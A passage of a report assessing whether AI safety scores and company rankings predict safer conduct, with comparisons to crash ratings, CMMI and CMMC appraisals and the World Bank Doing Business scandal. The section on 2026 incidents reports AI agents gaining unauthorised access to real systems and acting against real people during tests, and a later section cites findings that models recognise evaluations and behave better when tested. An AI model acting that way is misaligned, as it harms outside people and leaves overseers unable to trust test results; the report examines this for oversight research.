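Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. They found no clear difference for minor injuries.

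Some of the benefit came from weight. In a collision between two cars, the heavier one changes speed less, which protects its driver, but a crash test against a fixed barrier doesn't measure that protection. Three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average, compared with 1,260 kg for two-star cars. Adjusting for weight reduced the three-star cars' advantage over two-star cars from a 34% lower ratio to a 16% lower one. For four-star cars, the advantage fell from 29% to 21%.

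Later Swedish data support the main finding. In a 2019 paper, *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues analysed about 200,000 two-car crashes. Five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than two-star cars, and a 40% lower risk (±16 percentage points) of fatal injury.

Among about 1,260 people in British frontal crashes, those in better-rated cars were not significantly less likely to die or be severely hurt, but the margins of error were wide enough to be compatible with the Swedish results.

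The evidence on whether car safety ratings predict injuries to pedestrians is mixed. In *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer review a European project that found no significant relationship between a car's pedestrian rating and the severity of pedestrians' injuries in Britain, France or Germany. A later German study of 7,576 accidents found that each extra point in the pedestrian test reduced the probability of death by 2.5%. Evidence that a rating predicts injuries to drivers doesn't establish that it predicts injuries to other people.

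Lie and Tingvall also warned that their results might not hold for individual car models, and that manufacturers who take safety seriously may simply do well both in tests and on the road. If that explains why the ratings predict injuries, a buyer can still use them, but a manufacturer can't assume that earning another star will make its cars safer. Good management could similarly explain the link between CMM levels and software quality.

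### Why cars were easier

Researchers could validate the star ratings because serious crashes are common, and the police record them whether or not the manufacturer wants them to. Injuries are also much easier to recognise than undiscovered security flaws. The test closely resembles the outcome it is meant to predict, since both concern what happens to people when a car hits something.

Euro NCAP stars rate a product, however, while most AI safety scores rate a company's practices and publications. The Euro NCAP studies show that a good product test can predict harm, which is more relevant to tests of AI models than to governance grades. The Scorecard is closer to a company safety score, but its predictive record is much less clear.

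A score also needs to separate the things it rates. Bäumer and colleagues report that 305 of the 437 car models tested between 2009 and 2019 got five stars. To tell good cars apart, Euro NCAP has to keep making its tests harder, and researchers then have to check the new ratings. The AI Safety Index has the opposite problem in Existential Safety, where six of the nine companies got an F, so those grades can't predict any differences among the six.

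### Has anyone tested an AI safety score this way?

No one appears to have published a test of whether companies that score well on AI safety later keep more of their commitments, have fewer serious incidents or do better in independent tests.

Counting broken promises may be a misleading way to test safety scores. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to agreed danger limits. These four companies rank highest in the institute's index, so a simple count of abandoned pledges would suggest that a high score predicts bad conduct.

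But a company can only abandon a pledge it has made. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, so they had far fewer pledges to abandon. As with open-source packages, companies that make their practices visible also give outsiders more failures to count. The number of broken promises is therefore a poor outcome measure, though this doesn't excuse the four companies, which the institute's reviewers criticised for breaking theirs.

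### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic ranked first in the July 2026 index, which used evidence up to 3 June. On 30 July, the company disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had reached real systems during testing.

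In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a separate case in its *Incident Report*. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, and one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple. In October, AISI published a further investigation, and Anthropic reported other unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and internal use.

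The incidents are serious, but they don't support the conclusion that the index ranked the wrong company first, because the number of known incidents depends on much more than how careful a company is.

The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic scanned its records for signs that models had reached the internet, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. A company that had never run such a scan could also report no further incidents, but its report would be very weak evidence that none had occurred. Anthropic's result depends on how well Claude recognises misconduct by Claude models.

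The amount and type of testing also affect how many incidents a company has. AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what they can do, so its results don't show how often the released products would misbehave. A company whose models AISI never tested couldn't have had an incident in AISI's tests.

A model's capability also affects the failure count. A weak model may try unsuccessfully to break into a system, or never get far enough to try. A developer with worse precautions can therefore have a clean record because its models are less capable.

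The expected number of known incidents is roughly the number of tests, times the chance of an incident in each test, times the chance that someone detects and reports it. Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, runs 100,000 tests, has one incident per 20,000 tests, and detects and reports 80% of its incidents. A competitor runs 5,000 tests, has one incident per 2,500, and detects and reports 25%. We would expect four known incidents at Larkfield and an average of 0.5 at the competitor, even though the competitor's incident rate per test is eight times higher.

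| | Larkfield | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Incidents that occur | 5 | 2 |
| Incidents that become known | 4 | 0.5 on average |

Larkfield's tests are one-eighth as likely to go wrong, but it has eight times as many known incidents. Outsiders would need the number of tests and the detection rate to work out the failure rate per test, and companies rarely publish either.

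AISI's test avoids some of these problems because the same organisation tested models from two companies. If both models attempted the same task equally often under the same conditions, the difference between their results would be evidence about their behaviour. But this is only one comparison, between the two highest-ranked companies, and a difference in capability could explain part of the gap.

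Someone also has to decide whose failure each incident was. In all four cases that Anthropic assessed, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The models' behaviour, the partner's set-up and Anthropic's checks on that set-up all contributed. An index of company practice should probably give more weight to the missing checks than to how a model behaved after receiving false information.

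The incidents don't confirm the index either. Anthropic's disclosures are evidence of openness, which the index rewards, but openness about a failure doesn't show that the company took reasonable precautions beforehand. Some of the incidents may also have happened before 3 June and become public later, in which case they couldn't test a prediction based on evidence up to that date.

The incidents show that ranking first in the index does not mean a company is safe. Anthropic ranked first with an overall grade of only C+ and a D+ for Existential Safety, so serious incidents there are not surprising. It is unknown whether lower-ranked companies would have done worse under the same tests.

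### Nine companies are not enough

Even with perfect records, nine companies provide little statistical evidence. For n companies, the smallest correlation that counts as significant at the 5% level is

r = t/√(t² + n − 2)

where t comes from a standard table and is about 2.36 for nine companies. This gives r = 0.67. A weaker correlation between scores and later failures could easily be due to chance.

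A correlation of 0.67 would be unusually strong for this kind of score. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would still be useful, a study of nine companies would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it, and nearly 200 if the true correlation were 0.2, about as strong as the one in the 2022 Scorecard study.

A statistically significant result would also leave a lot of uncertainty. With nine companies and an observed correlation of 0.67, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.92, so the score could predict failures very well or hardly at all.

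Catastrophes are even harder to study, because we hope never to see one. Suppose the nine companies have gone two years, or 18 company-years in total, without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per company per year, the probability of seeing none is e^(−18λ), which stays above 5% until λ reaches about 3/18, or 0.17. The record is therefore compatible with rates up to about 0.17, or an average of 1.5 catastrophes a year across the nine companies.

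We would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe to bring that upper limit down to 1%, which would take nine companies about 33 years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. That is unlikely while models are becoming more capable, so a clean record with last year's models is weak evidence about the safety of next year's.

Even a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether the ranking predicts failures. If all nine companies were equally dangerous, there would still be a two-in-three chance of it happening at a company outside the top three.

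### Do the conditions that helped software studies hold for AI?

The best studies of the CMM had advantages that AI researchers mostly lack. In the twenty-year study of an inventory system, for example, higher maturity reduced development defects much less when a project's requirements were unclear. A general-purpose AI model can't have a complete list of requirements, because users ask it for things that nobody foresaw. Some safety tasks are much better defined, such as protecting a model's weights from theft or publishing test results on the day of release. Scores for safety practice are more likely to predict success at those tasks than at making a model behave well in every situation.

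Defects in the inventory system were also fairly easy to count, because the developer and the customer checked each other's reports. Nobody does this for a chatbot with millions of users. The Future of Life Institute describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots from OpenAI and Google encouraged people to harm themselves before they died by suicide, but a lawsuit doesn't establish how much the chatbot contributed. Sometimes even the company doesn't know what happened. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, and he said he didn't know how Anthropic's system had been used.

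The inventory team worked on similar projects for two decades, so researchers could compare early projects with late ones. AI companies' frequent model releases also provide repeated cases, but each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't, and the safeguards and tests change with it. A rise in serious incidents could mean that a company has become less careful, or that its precautions have improved more slowly than its models.

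### A study that researchers could run now

A useful study would start with outcomes that occur often enough to count within a year or two.

| Outcome | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-through | Share of checkable commitments that a company keeps on time | Some companies promise little, or promise it vaguely |
| Independent tests | Failures per 1,000 attempts at the same tasks | Models differ in capability |
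| Serious incidents | Incidents per million transcripts, using the same search | Companies must agree to the search |

Follow-through is the most practical of these. Researchers would list what each company had promised to do in the coming year, such as letting outsiders test a model before release or reviewing its safety framework by a certain date. Wang and colleagues have already scored companies against their commitments to the White House, so the method isn't new. A validation study would have to record the safety scores first and check the commitments afterwards.

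Vague language is the main obstacle to checking whether companies keep their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions, including pausing development. Nobody can tell whether a company has broken a promise to consider something. Before they know the outcomes, two researchers should therefore decide independently which commitments can be checked, and publish how often they agreed.

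The researchers would also need to save a copy of every framework at the start, because outsiders can't easily follow later changes if nobody records what changed and why. If a company withdraws a promise before it is due, the researchers should record the withdrawal separately from promises the company kept or broke. Otherwise a company could get a perfect record by withdrawing every promise it was about to break.

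A company with two easy promises could still look better than one with twenty ambitious ones. The study could reduce this problem by reporting separate results for duties that several companies share. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. Once regulators start making decisions, their findings will provide an outcome that companies don't report themselves.

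For independent tests, the study could borrow pairing from the car-crash research. A tester would give models from two companies the same tasks, number of attempts and access to tools, with each model's normal safeguards switched on. Comparing only models capable of the harm in question would keep a model from passing just because it is weak. For incidents, companies could run the same search over equal numbers of transcripts, much as Anthropic searched its own, preferably with an outsider checking a sample.

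The safety score must exclude the outcome it is tested against, which the Scorecard's total seems to include. Researchers who test the AI Safety Index against incidents or test results should therefore leave out Current Harms, which includes both.

The researchers should also choose one main comparison in advance. If they tested six domains against four outcomes, they would have 24 correlations, and about one would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

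They should then compare the index with a simpler predictor, such as each company's record of keeping promises in the previous year. If that record predicts future conduct just as well, the expert grading adds nothing to the prediction, though the index may still be a convenient summary.

Counting promises instead of companies makes the sample look bigger than it is. Suppose three high-scoring companies together keep 24 of 30 promises and three low-scoring ones keep 15 of 30, a difference of 30 percentage points. If all 60 promises were independent, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the difference would be statistically significant. But one company's promises depend on the same managers and budget. If outcomes within a company have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 22 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

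Adding more companies would therefore help more than adding more promises from the same companies. SaferAI has already scored twelve frameworks, and a study could include smaller developers that the AI Safety Index leaves out. Researchers could also follow the same companies through several editions of the index and check whether their conduct improves after their scores rise, allowing for changes in the index itself.

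If the scores predicted whether companies keep these promises, buyers and regulators would have a reason to take the scores more seriously, but they still would not know whether keeping the promises prevents harm. Researchers could partly test that by checking whether outsiders find fewer serious problems in models from companies that completed the tests they had promised.

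## Can an organisation raise its score without becoming safer?

Once buyers and regulators rely on a score, organisations have a reason to raise it. Some will become safer, but others may turn to gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Gaming doesn't have to be dishonest. Larkfield, the invented AI developer, could raise its score without lying if it spent a month rewriting its policies in the words that assessors look for, but its models would be no safer.

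Proving that anyone has gamed a score is much harder than thinking of ways to do it. The best-documented cases come from defence contracting and the World Bank.

### When CMMI levels helped to win contracts

*Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) reports that many US Department of Defense programmes asked bidders for a particular level of CMMI, the CMM's successor, although the department had no policy requiring one. Companies advertised their levels and highlighted them in proposals. Curtis told TechTarget that aerospace firms were "very motivated" to reach level 5 because they wanted defence contracts.

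Officials then noticed that some suppliers worked at a lower level than the one they had earned. Government and industry representatives listed the problems at a workshop in September 2005, and a government team confirmed them the following spring. Data from the agency that manages defence contracts showed the same mismatch between claimed levels and performance. Schaeffer and colleagues give no figures, so we can't tell how common the mismatch was.

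Part of the problem was that in a large corporation, it was often unclear which unit had earned the level, and the sample of projects appraised didn't always represent that unit. Suppose Brackwell, the invented contractor, has 40 projects but follows the required practices in only ten. If appraisers choose four projects at random, there is about a 0.2% chance that all four will be among those ten. If Brackwell chooses them, it can pass every time. Random selection helps a lot but doesn't eliminate the problem. If Brackwell followed the practices in 32 of its projects, there would be a 39% chance that four random projects all came from those 32.

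A buyer might learn little about the next project from even an accurate appraisal, because some companies were slow to use their appraised processes on new work or didn't use them at all.

The top levels also let organisations choose easy targets. Organisations at levels 4 and 5 had to manage selected processes with statistics, and some selected just one small process. A company could pick one that was easy to measure and made no difference to its customers. Other organisations tried to measure everything, so the narrow choices don't prove gaming. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute both extremes to confusion about what the levels required.

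Companies could also have one of their own employees lead the appraisal. Curtis said that when an outsourcing firm claims level 5, "you do have to ask" who did the assessment.

The CMMI's sponsors responded with new rules in version 1.2 of the model. The right-hand column shows what each rule leaves open.

| Problem | New rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A level never expired | It lasts three years at most | Practices can lapse in between |
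| Nobody knew which unit held the level | A disclosure statement names the units and projects, and gives the share of projects sampled | Buyers have to read it |
| An employee could lead the appraisal | The lead appraiser must come from outside | Employees can still join the team |
| Level 4 and 5 work could be trivial | The lead appraiser checks that the chosen processes matter to the business | It depends on the appraiser's judgement |
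| Some appraisals were poor | The SEI reviews results before the company can advertise them | Reviewers may miss evidence that the appraisers never saw |

The department also recommended looking at ratings for individual processes instead of a single level. A buyer who needs good testing can then check the testing rating, and a supplier gains less from being good at other processes.

There seems to be no published comparison of appraisals from before and after the new rules, but some abuse continued. The CMMI Institute, which now runs CMMI, reports in its notice *Data Sufficiency* several cases in which lead appraisers received documents that didn't belong to the organisation they were appraising. This is the clearest sign of cheating in the CMMI evidence, although a few cases could be honest mix-ups. The notice doesn't give the total number of appraisals.

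Under a CMMI Institute policy (2025), auditors check as many appraisals as possible, especially those at levels 4 and 5. They normally do this online, which probably works better for spotting inconsistent documents than practices that staff follow only while an appraiser is watching. Buyers can check a company's claim in the institute's public register, where each listing stays for three years.

### Who checks a defence contractor's cybersecurity?

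The Department of Defense has since created a separate Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) with three levels. Contractors assess themselves at level 1. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and SecurityWeek explains that a contract may call for either a self-assessment or an assessment by an accredited outside firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, and government assessors check compliance every three years. As with Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the level a contractor needs depends on what it has to protect.

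Contractors already had to follow most of these requirements before CMMC, and they reported their own scores. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, calls self-assessment a "failed methodology" and says contractors misreported their compliance. It has a stake in outside assessment, but it also admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report a security gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure.

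Enforcement cases also provide evidence of gaming. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores. A separate $875,000 settlement concerned missing security measures and false scores. A settlement isn't a court verdict, but these cases are much stronger evidence of gaming than a general mismatch between levels and performance.

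Outside assessment has a different weakness, a conflict of interest, because the contractor chooses and pays the assessor. More than 110 firms offer level 2 assessments, and a strict one could lose customers to a lenient one. The Cyber AB presents the efficiency of this market as a strength. Neither its account nor the lawyers' contains any sign that assessors have passed contractors who should have failed. Fuentes and colleagues cite industry reports that assessments have uncovered breaches of export rules the contractors hadn't known about.

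Outside assessment can also lead organisations to do work only to satisfy the assessor. To pass its own assessment, the Cyber AB spent a lot of time on "exercises solely to satisfy assessment expectations", such as wording risk assessments to include the assessors' keywords. It thought most of the required paperwork did little to reduce risk, but found multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, the most useful single requirement. Bach warned in 1994 that formal processes often split in two, with a simplified version for show and a richer one that people follow "undercover".

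CMMC was due to make outside assessments mandatory from 10 November 2026 for contractors handling certain sensitive information. On 13 July, the department suspended that phase and began a 60-day review. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed high costs and a severe shortage of assessors, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Fuentes and colleagues quote official estimates of about $105,000 for an outside assessment, which is about 70% of the $148,200 estimated for a small business to meet the requirements in its first year.

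Contractors must still assess themselves and post their scores, and a senior official must confirm compliance every year. A false confirmation can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, even if the official was only reckless about whether it was true. About 2,000 contractors had passed an outside level 2 assessment by August.

The department received over 1,100 responses to its review, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came from contractors affected by the programme, so they are better evidence of its cost than of its effect on security. The department had also asked whether self-assessments improve security in practice, although it already relied on them. In late October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-running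 problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### How China regained seven places

In the CMMI and CMMC cases, the suspicion falls on the organisations being scored, but at the World Bank the people producing the score changed it. The Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. In October 2017, the 2018 edition was about to go to the printer with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their ranking, and the Bank was in sensitive negotiations to raise more capital from its member countries.

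Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Aides to the president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. Doing so would have raised China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled it out for political reasons. The team also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same rule would have helped competing countries too.

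Instead, a few team leaders looked for individual data points that they could plausibly change without affecting other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the team could defend the higher mark. Debatable judgements like this are the easiest part of a score to manipulate, because each one looks reasonable on its own. An outsider could not spot the manipulation without knowing that the team had started from the rank it wanted.

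The 2020 edition had similar problems. A draft list of the most improved countries had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, who supervised the report, had an employee check Jordan's data, which was correct. According to the investigators, the team then raised Saudi Arabia's score to put it ahead of Jordan. They also found that Djankov had ordered the team to ignore three of Azerbaijan's reforms, so pressure on a rater can lower a score as well as raise it.

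Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes and didn't accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. The Bank's own review had already established that the data changed, so the dispute is only about who was responsible.

The investigators also pointed to the Bank's sale of advice to governments, some of it on matters the index measured. Saudi Arabia was a major customer. Even if nobody changes a score for a paying client, the Bank benefits when a client's rank improves because its advice looks effective. Staff had no written rules to cite when managers demanded changes, and many feared for their jobs.

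The firm submitted its report on 15 September 2021. The World Bank (2021) announced the next day that it would discontinue the index.

### What AI companies could exploit

No one appears to have documented a comparable case of a company falsifying evidence for an AI safety score or a rater changing a grade under pressure. But AI safety scoring schemes have several of the same weaknesses.

SaferAI's ratings are the easiest to raise by writing for the assessor, because they are based only on the text of safety frameworks. A company with the median score could triple it by copying the best passages from other companies' frameworks. Those passages are easy to find, because Stelling and colleagues publish quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for every company on every criterion. Publishing this detail lets outsiders check the scores and helps honest companies improve, but it also shows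 every company how frameworks are marked.

A company could also adopt commitments that will never affect it, since SaferAI gives credit even for thresholds that are too high to matter. For example, Larkfield could promise to withdraw any model that has caused 10,000 deaths. That threshold is clear and measurable, but it would not require Larkfield to act until 10,000 people had died.

xAI's release of Grok 4 without the documentation it had promised is a real example of a score and a company's conduct coming apart. It shows that the promise deserved less trust than its score implied, but not that xAI made it to get a better score. The company may have intended to keep it and then decided to release the model sooner.

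A composite score also lets companies concentrate on whatever is easiest to improve. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, moving from the lowest mark to the highest on this one would add about 0.07 points to the overall score (4.3/60). That is more than three times the margin by which OpenAI missed a C+. Answering a survey is useful, and companies that do it aren't cheating, but it takes far less effort than making a model safer.

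A score also depends on which of a company's systems is assessed. A benchmark run on its public chatbot reveals little about a more powerful model that only its staff can use, so the company could score well while being careless with the internal model.

The clearest conflict of interest on the raters' side is that SaferAI helped G42 with its framework and then ranked it third. This resembles the World Bank's advisory work, but SaferAI disclosed it, and there is no evidence that it favoured G42. G42 could also have earned its score under fair marking, because anyone who knows the criteria well will tend to write a framework that meets them. Its score would still be less comparable with those of companies that had no such help. Asking people with no connection to SaferAI to score G42's framework would test for favouritism, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of knowing the criteria.

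### Safety tests that more capable models pass

A company can also get better results on safety benchmarks without working on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined language models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score and checked how closely it correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

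Some benchmarks didn't follow this pattern. More capable models looked more dangerous on tests of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, its users are safer in that respect. But the developer would probably have made that improvement anyway for commercial reasons, so it is weak evidence of the company's commitment to safety.

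One remedy is to compare each model with others of similar capability. Suppose the usual score on a safety test is 20 + 0.6 × capability. Larkfield's old model has a capability of 50 and scores 52, and its new one has a capability of 75 and scores 64.

| Model | Capability | Usual safety score | Actual safety score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| New | 75 | 65 | 64 | −1 |

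The new model scores 12 points higher than the old one, but it did slightly worse than expected, while the old one did slightly better. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs to know its actual score, but someone judging Larkfield's safety work should look at the difference between the actual and expected scores.

The models Ren and colleagues tested are now old, so the correlations they found may not hold for current models and benchmarks. More recently, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its safety, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

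### Do published promises help anyway?

A well-written framework can still be useful because a published promise gives others something to enforce. A company can easily copy a competitor's commitment, but it may then have to keep it. California's SB 53 allows fines for companies that violate their published frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. Companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

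The defence cases support this reply to some extent. The False Claims Act has made some inaccurate self-assessments expensive, though it doesn't guarantee accurate ones. It also lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, so a company that inflates its score risks a lawsuit from any employee who knows the real one.

SB 53's fines are a much weaker deterrent. A large developer could easily gain more from releasing a major model a few weeks early than it would lose to the maximum fine of $1 million. A regulator would also struggle to fine a company that promised only to consider a safety measure, considered it and decided against it.

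Enforcement can also weaken promises. A score like SaferAI's rewards firm commitments, but a law that punishes companies for breaking them gives cautious lawyers a reason to make them vague. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation, though this doesn't show that the law was responsible. Enforcement also can't fix a threshold that is too high, because Larkfield wouldn't break its promise until the 10,000th death.

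Publishing a framework is still better than keeping it secret, because outsiders can criticise a bad threshold if they can read it, and a broken promise is easier to prove than a general lack of care. But a framework's score should count for more once someone has checked that the company follows it.

### Audits that are harder to game

The best evidence on how to do such checks comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements.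 Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

This experiment is especially useful because it measured the harm as well as the reports. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund and let an independent body assign the auditors. This might work less well for AI, because judging whether a company's tests are adequate takes much more interpretation than measuring smoke, and a second auditor could disagree with the first in good faith.

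Unannounced checks would help detect practices that a company performs only for an assessment. Davies has criticised CMMC for focusing on single points in time, according to SC Media. An AI auditor could arrive on a random day and ask for the safety tests behind the latest release, or report a fake incident and see how staff handle it. Unannounced checks would not fix bad criteria, because a company that always runs the wrong test would also run it on the day of the visit.

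Access to internal records is probably more valuable than surprise, because it would let auditors compare what a company promised with what it did. They could read test results that the company never published, or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. They would need to choose the records themselves, or they would face the same problem as the appraisers who saw only Brackwell's ten good projects. Companies have legitimate worries about leaks, which confidentiality rules can reduce. Some may respond to this access by writing less down, but an auditor could treat a missing record of a major decision as a failure in itself.

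Few companies have much of this in place even internally. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks 0% for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also 0%.

The organisations that publish scores need checks too. Machen and colleagues recommended that the World Bank have outsiders routinely audit the *Doing Business* data, release the data to researchers, and keep rankings within the team until they were final. The Future of Life Institute could let an auditor compare its reviewers' confidential grades with the published averages. Raters could also fix their criteria before collecting evidence and publish a log of any later score changes, with reasons. If *Doing Business* had kept such a log, readers would have seen three late changes, all in China's favour.

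The US government suspended outside CMMC assessments in defence because of their cost, but cost is a weaker objection for advanced AI. CMMC affects many small firms, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them could afford an audit costing a hundred times as much as a CMMC assessment. Finding auditors who understand these models and don't depend on their developers for work may be harder than paying for the audits.

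## Do published scores improve safety practice?

A score that companies can game may still do some good if it prompts them to fix real problems. Whether it does depends partly on how people use it. A company can use a score privately to find gaps in its own practices. Customers, employees and journalists can use it to pressure the company. A buyer or regulator can use it to decide who may sell or deploy a product.

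Finding gaps is the least demanding of these uses. Suppose an assessor gives Larkfield, the invented AI developer, 20 out of 100 for incident handling when a perfect assessment would give 30. Larkfield should still fix its incident handling first. Its managers can also ignore bad advice, because they know things the assessor doesn't. They gain nothing by misleading the assessor, since only they will read the report.

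Scoring errors matter much more if a regulator lets only companies with at least 60 points deploy their models. If a company deserves 57 and assessments vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, it has a 27% chance of passing. It also has a strong reason to look for a lenient assessor. Most of the people harmed by a wrong decision would be outside the company. The regulator needs to know that assessors agree near the pass mark, that companies below it cause more harm, and that faking a pass is difficult. Nobody has established any of this for AI company scores.

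Public pressure from a published score can improve safety practice even if the score is fairly inaccurate, but only if companies care about their scores and the criteria reward practices that reduce risk.

### What organisations did after a CMM assessment

The best evidence on internal use comes from Goldenson and Herbsleb's survey, conducted one to three years after CMM assessments. Nearly all respondents said their organisation had written an action plan, and almost 90% said it had set up teams to carry out the plan. Over 70% said it had tried changes in pilot projects, made them throughout the organisation, or both.

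Fewer respondents, about 56%, reported at least moderate success in dealing with the assessors' findings, including 31% who reported substantial success or better. Among respondents whose organisations had been at level 1, 77% said their organisation was still at that level.

Few respondents blamed the assessments. Over two-thirds said the findings had largely determined what their organisation worked on, and over 80% thought the CMM gave useful guidance on what to improve first. But many wanted more help with how to make the changes, and 72% said a lack of time and resources had often held improvement back. Everyone who reported marked success throughout their organisation also said senior managers monitored progress.

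The survey had no comparison group of organisations that weren't assessed. An organisation that agrees to an assessment probably already wants to improve, and might have made some of the same changes anyway.

### Comments are more useful than totals

If Larkfield learns only that its safety framework scored 18%, the median in SaferAI's study, it won't know what to change. Stelling and colleagues' published comments on each of their 65 criteria are much more useful. A company that scored 0% on the criterion for an executive in charge of risk can read Anthropic's framework, which scored 75% and was the only one to describe such a role in detail. That example also makes it harder to argue that committing to the role is impractical.

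The peer ceiling is the score a company would get by matching the best company on every criterion. It helps separate problems that companies can solve by copying each other from those that need new research. Companies have much more to copy on risk governance than on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that analysing the risks of advanced AI may require methods still in development.

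They also conclude that current frameworks, with their vague commitments, are better suited to internal improvement than to outside accountability.

The Future of Life Institute publishes recommendations alongside its grades. It told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and asked Google DeepMind to establish who has the authority to make safety decisions. Readers of the next edition can check whether the companies did these things, which is more informative than seeing a grade rise from C to C+.

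### Countries that competed for a higher rank

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which the Bank dropped after a data scandal, is a larger test of public pressure. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) quotes Bank staff who favoured a single rank because "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Many governments competed. Indonesia aimed for the top 40, Morocco for the top 50 and Russia for the top 20, according to the World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

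By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the ranking's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Those with committees rose an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Governments that were already keen on reform were probably more likely to set up a committee, so the difference doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

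Countries with committees also rose about 1.03 places in the ranking per reform, compared with 0.55 for countries without them. They may have chosen the reforms that counted most towards their rank. Doshi and colleagues compare this to teaching to the test, and take no position on whether the reforms were good.

The researchers also examined whether it became easier to start a business after the Bank published its first full ranking in 2006. The number of procedures, the time, the cost and the minimum capital required all fell, but regulations had already been getting lighter for years. After adjusting for that trend, they found a change only in procedures and cost, which initially dropped by about 2% and 5%. Both results were significant only at the looser 10% level. The test may have missed some of the effect, because the Bank had published data since 2002 and lists of the best and worst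 countries in 2005.

An experiment with 150 US investment professionals gives clearer evidence of how a rank can create pressure. Everyone read the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income in an unnamed emerging economy. Some also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. All of them then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, from 1 to 7.

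| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th rather than 130th | +1.1 |
| Ranked 130th rather than unranked | −1.0 |
| Ranked 30th rather than unranked | +0.2 (not significant) |

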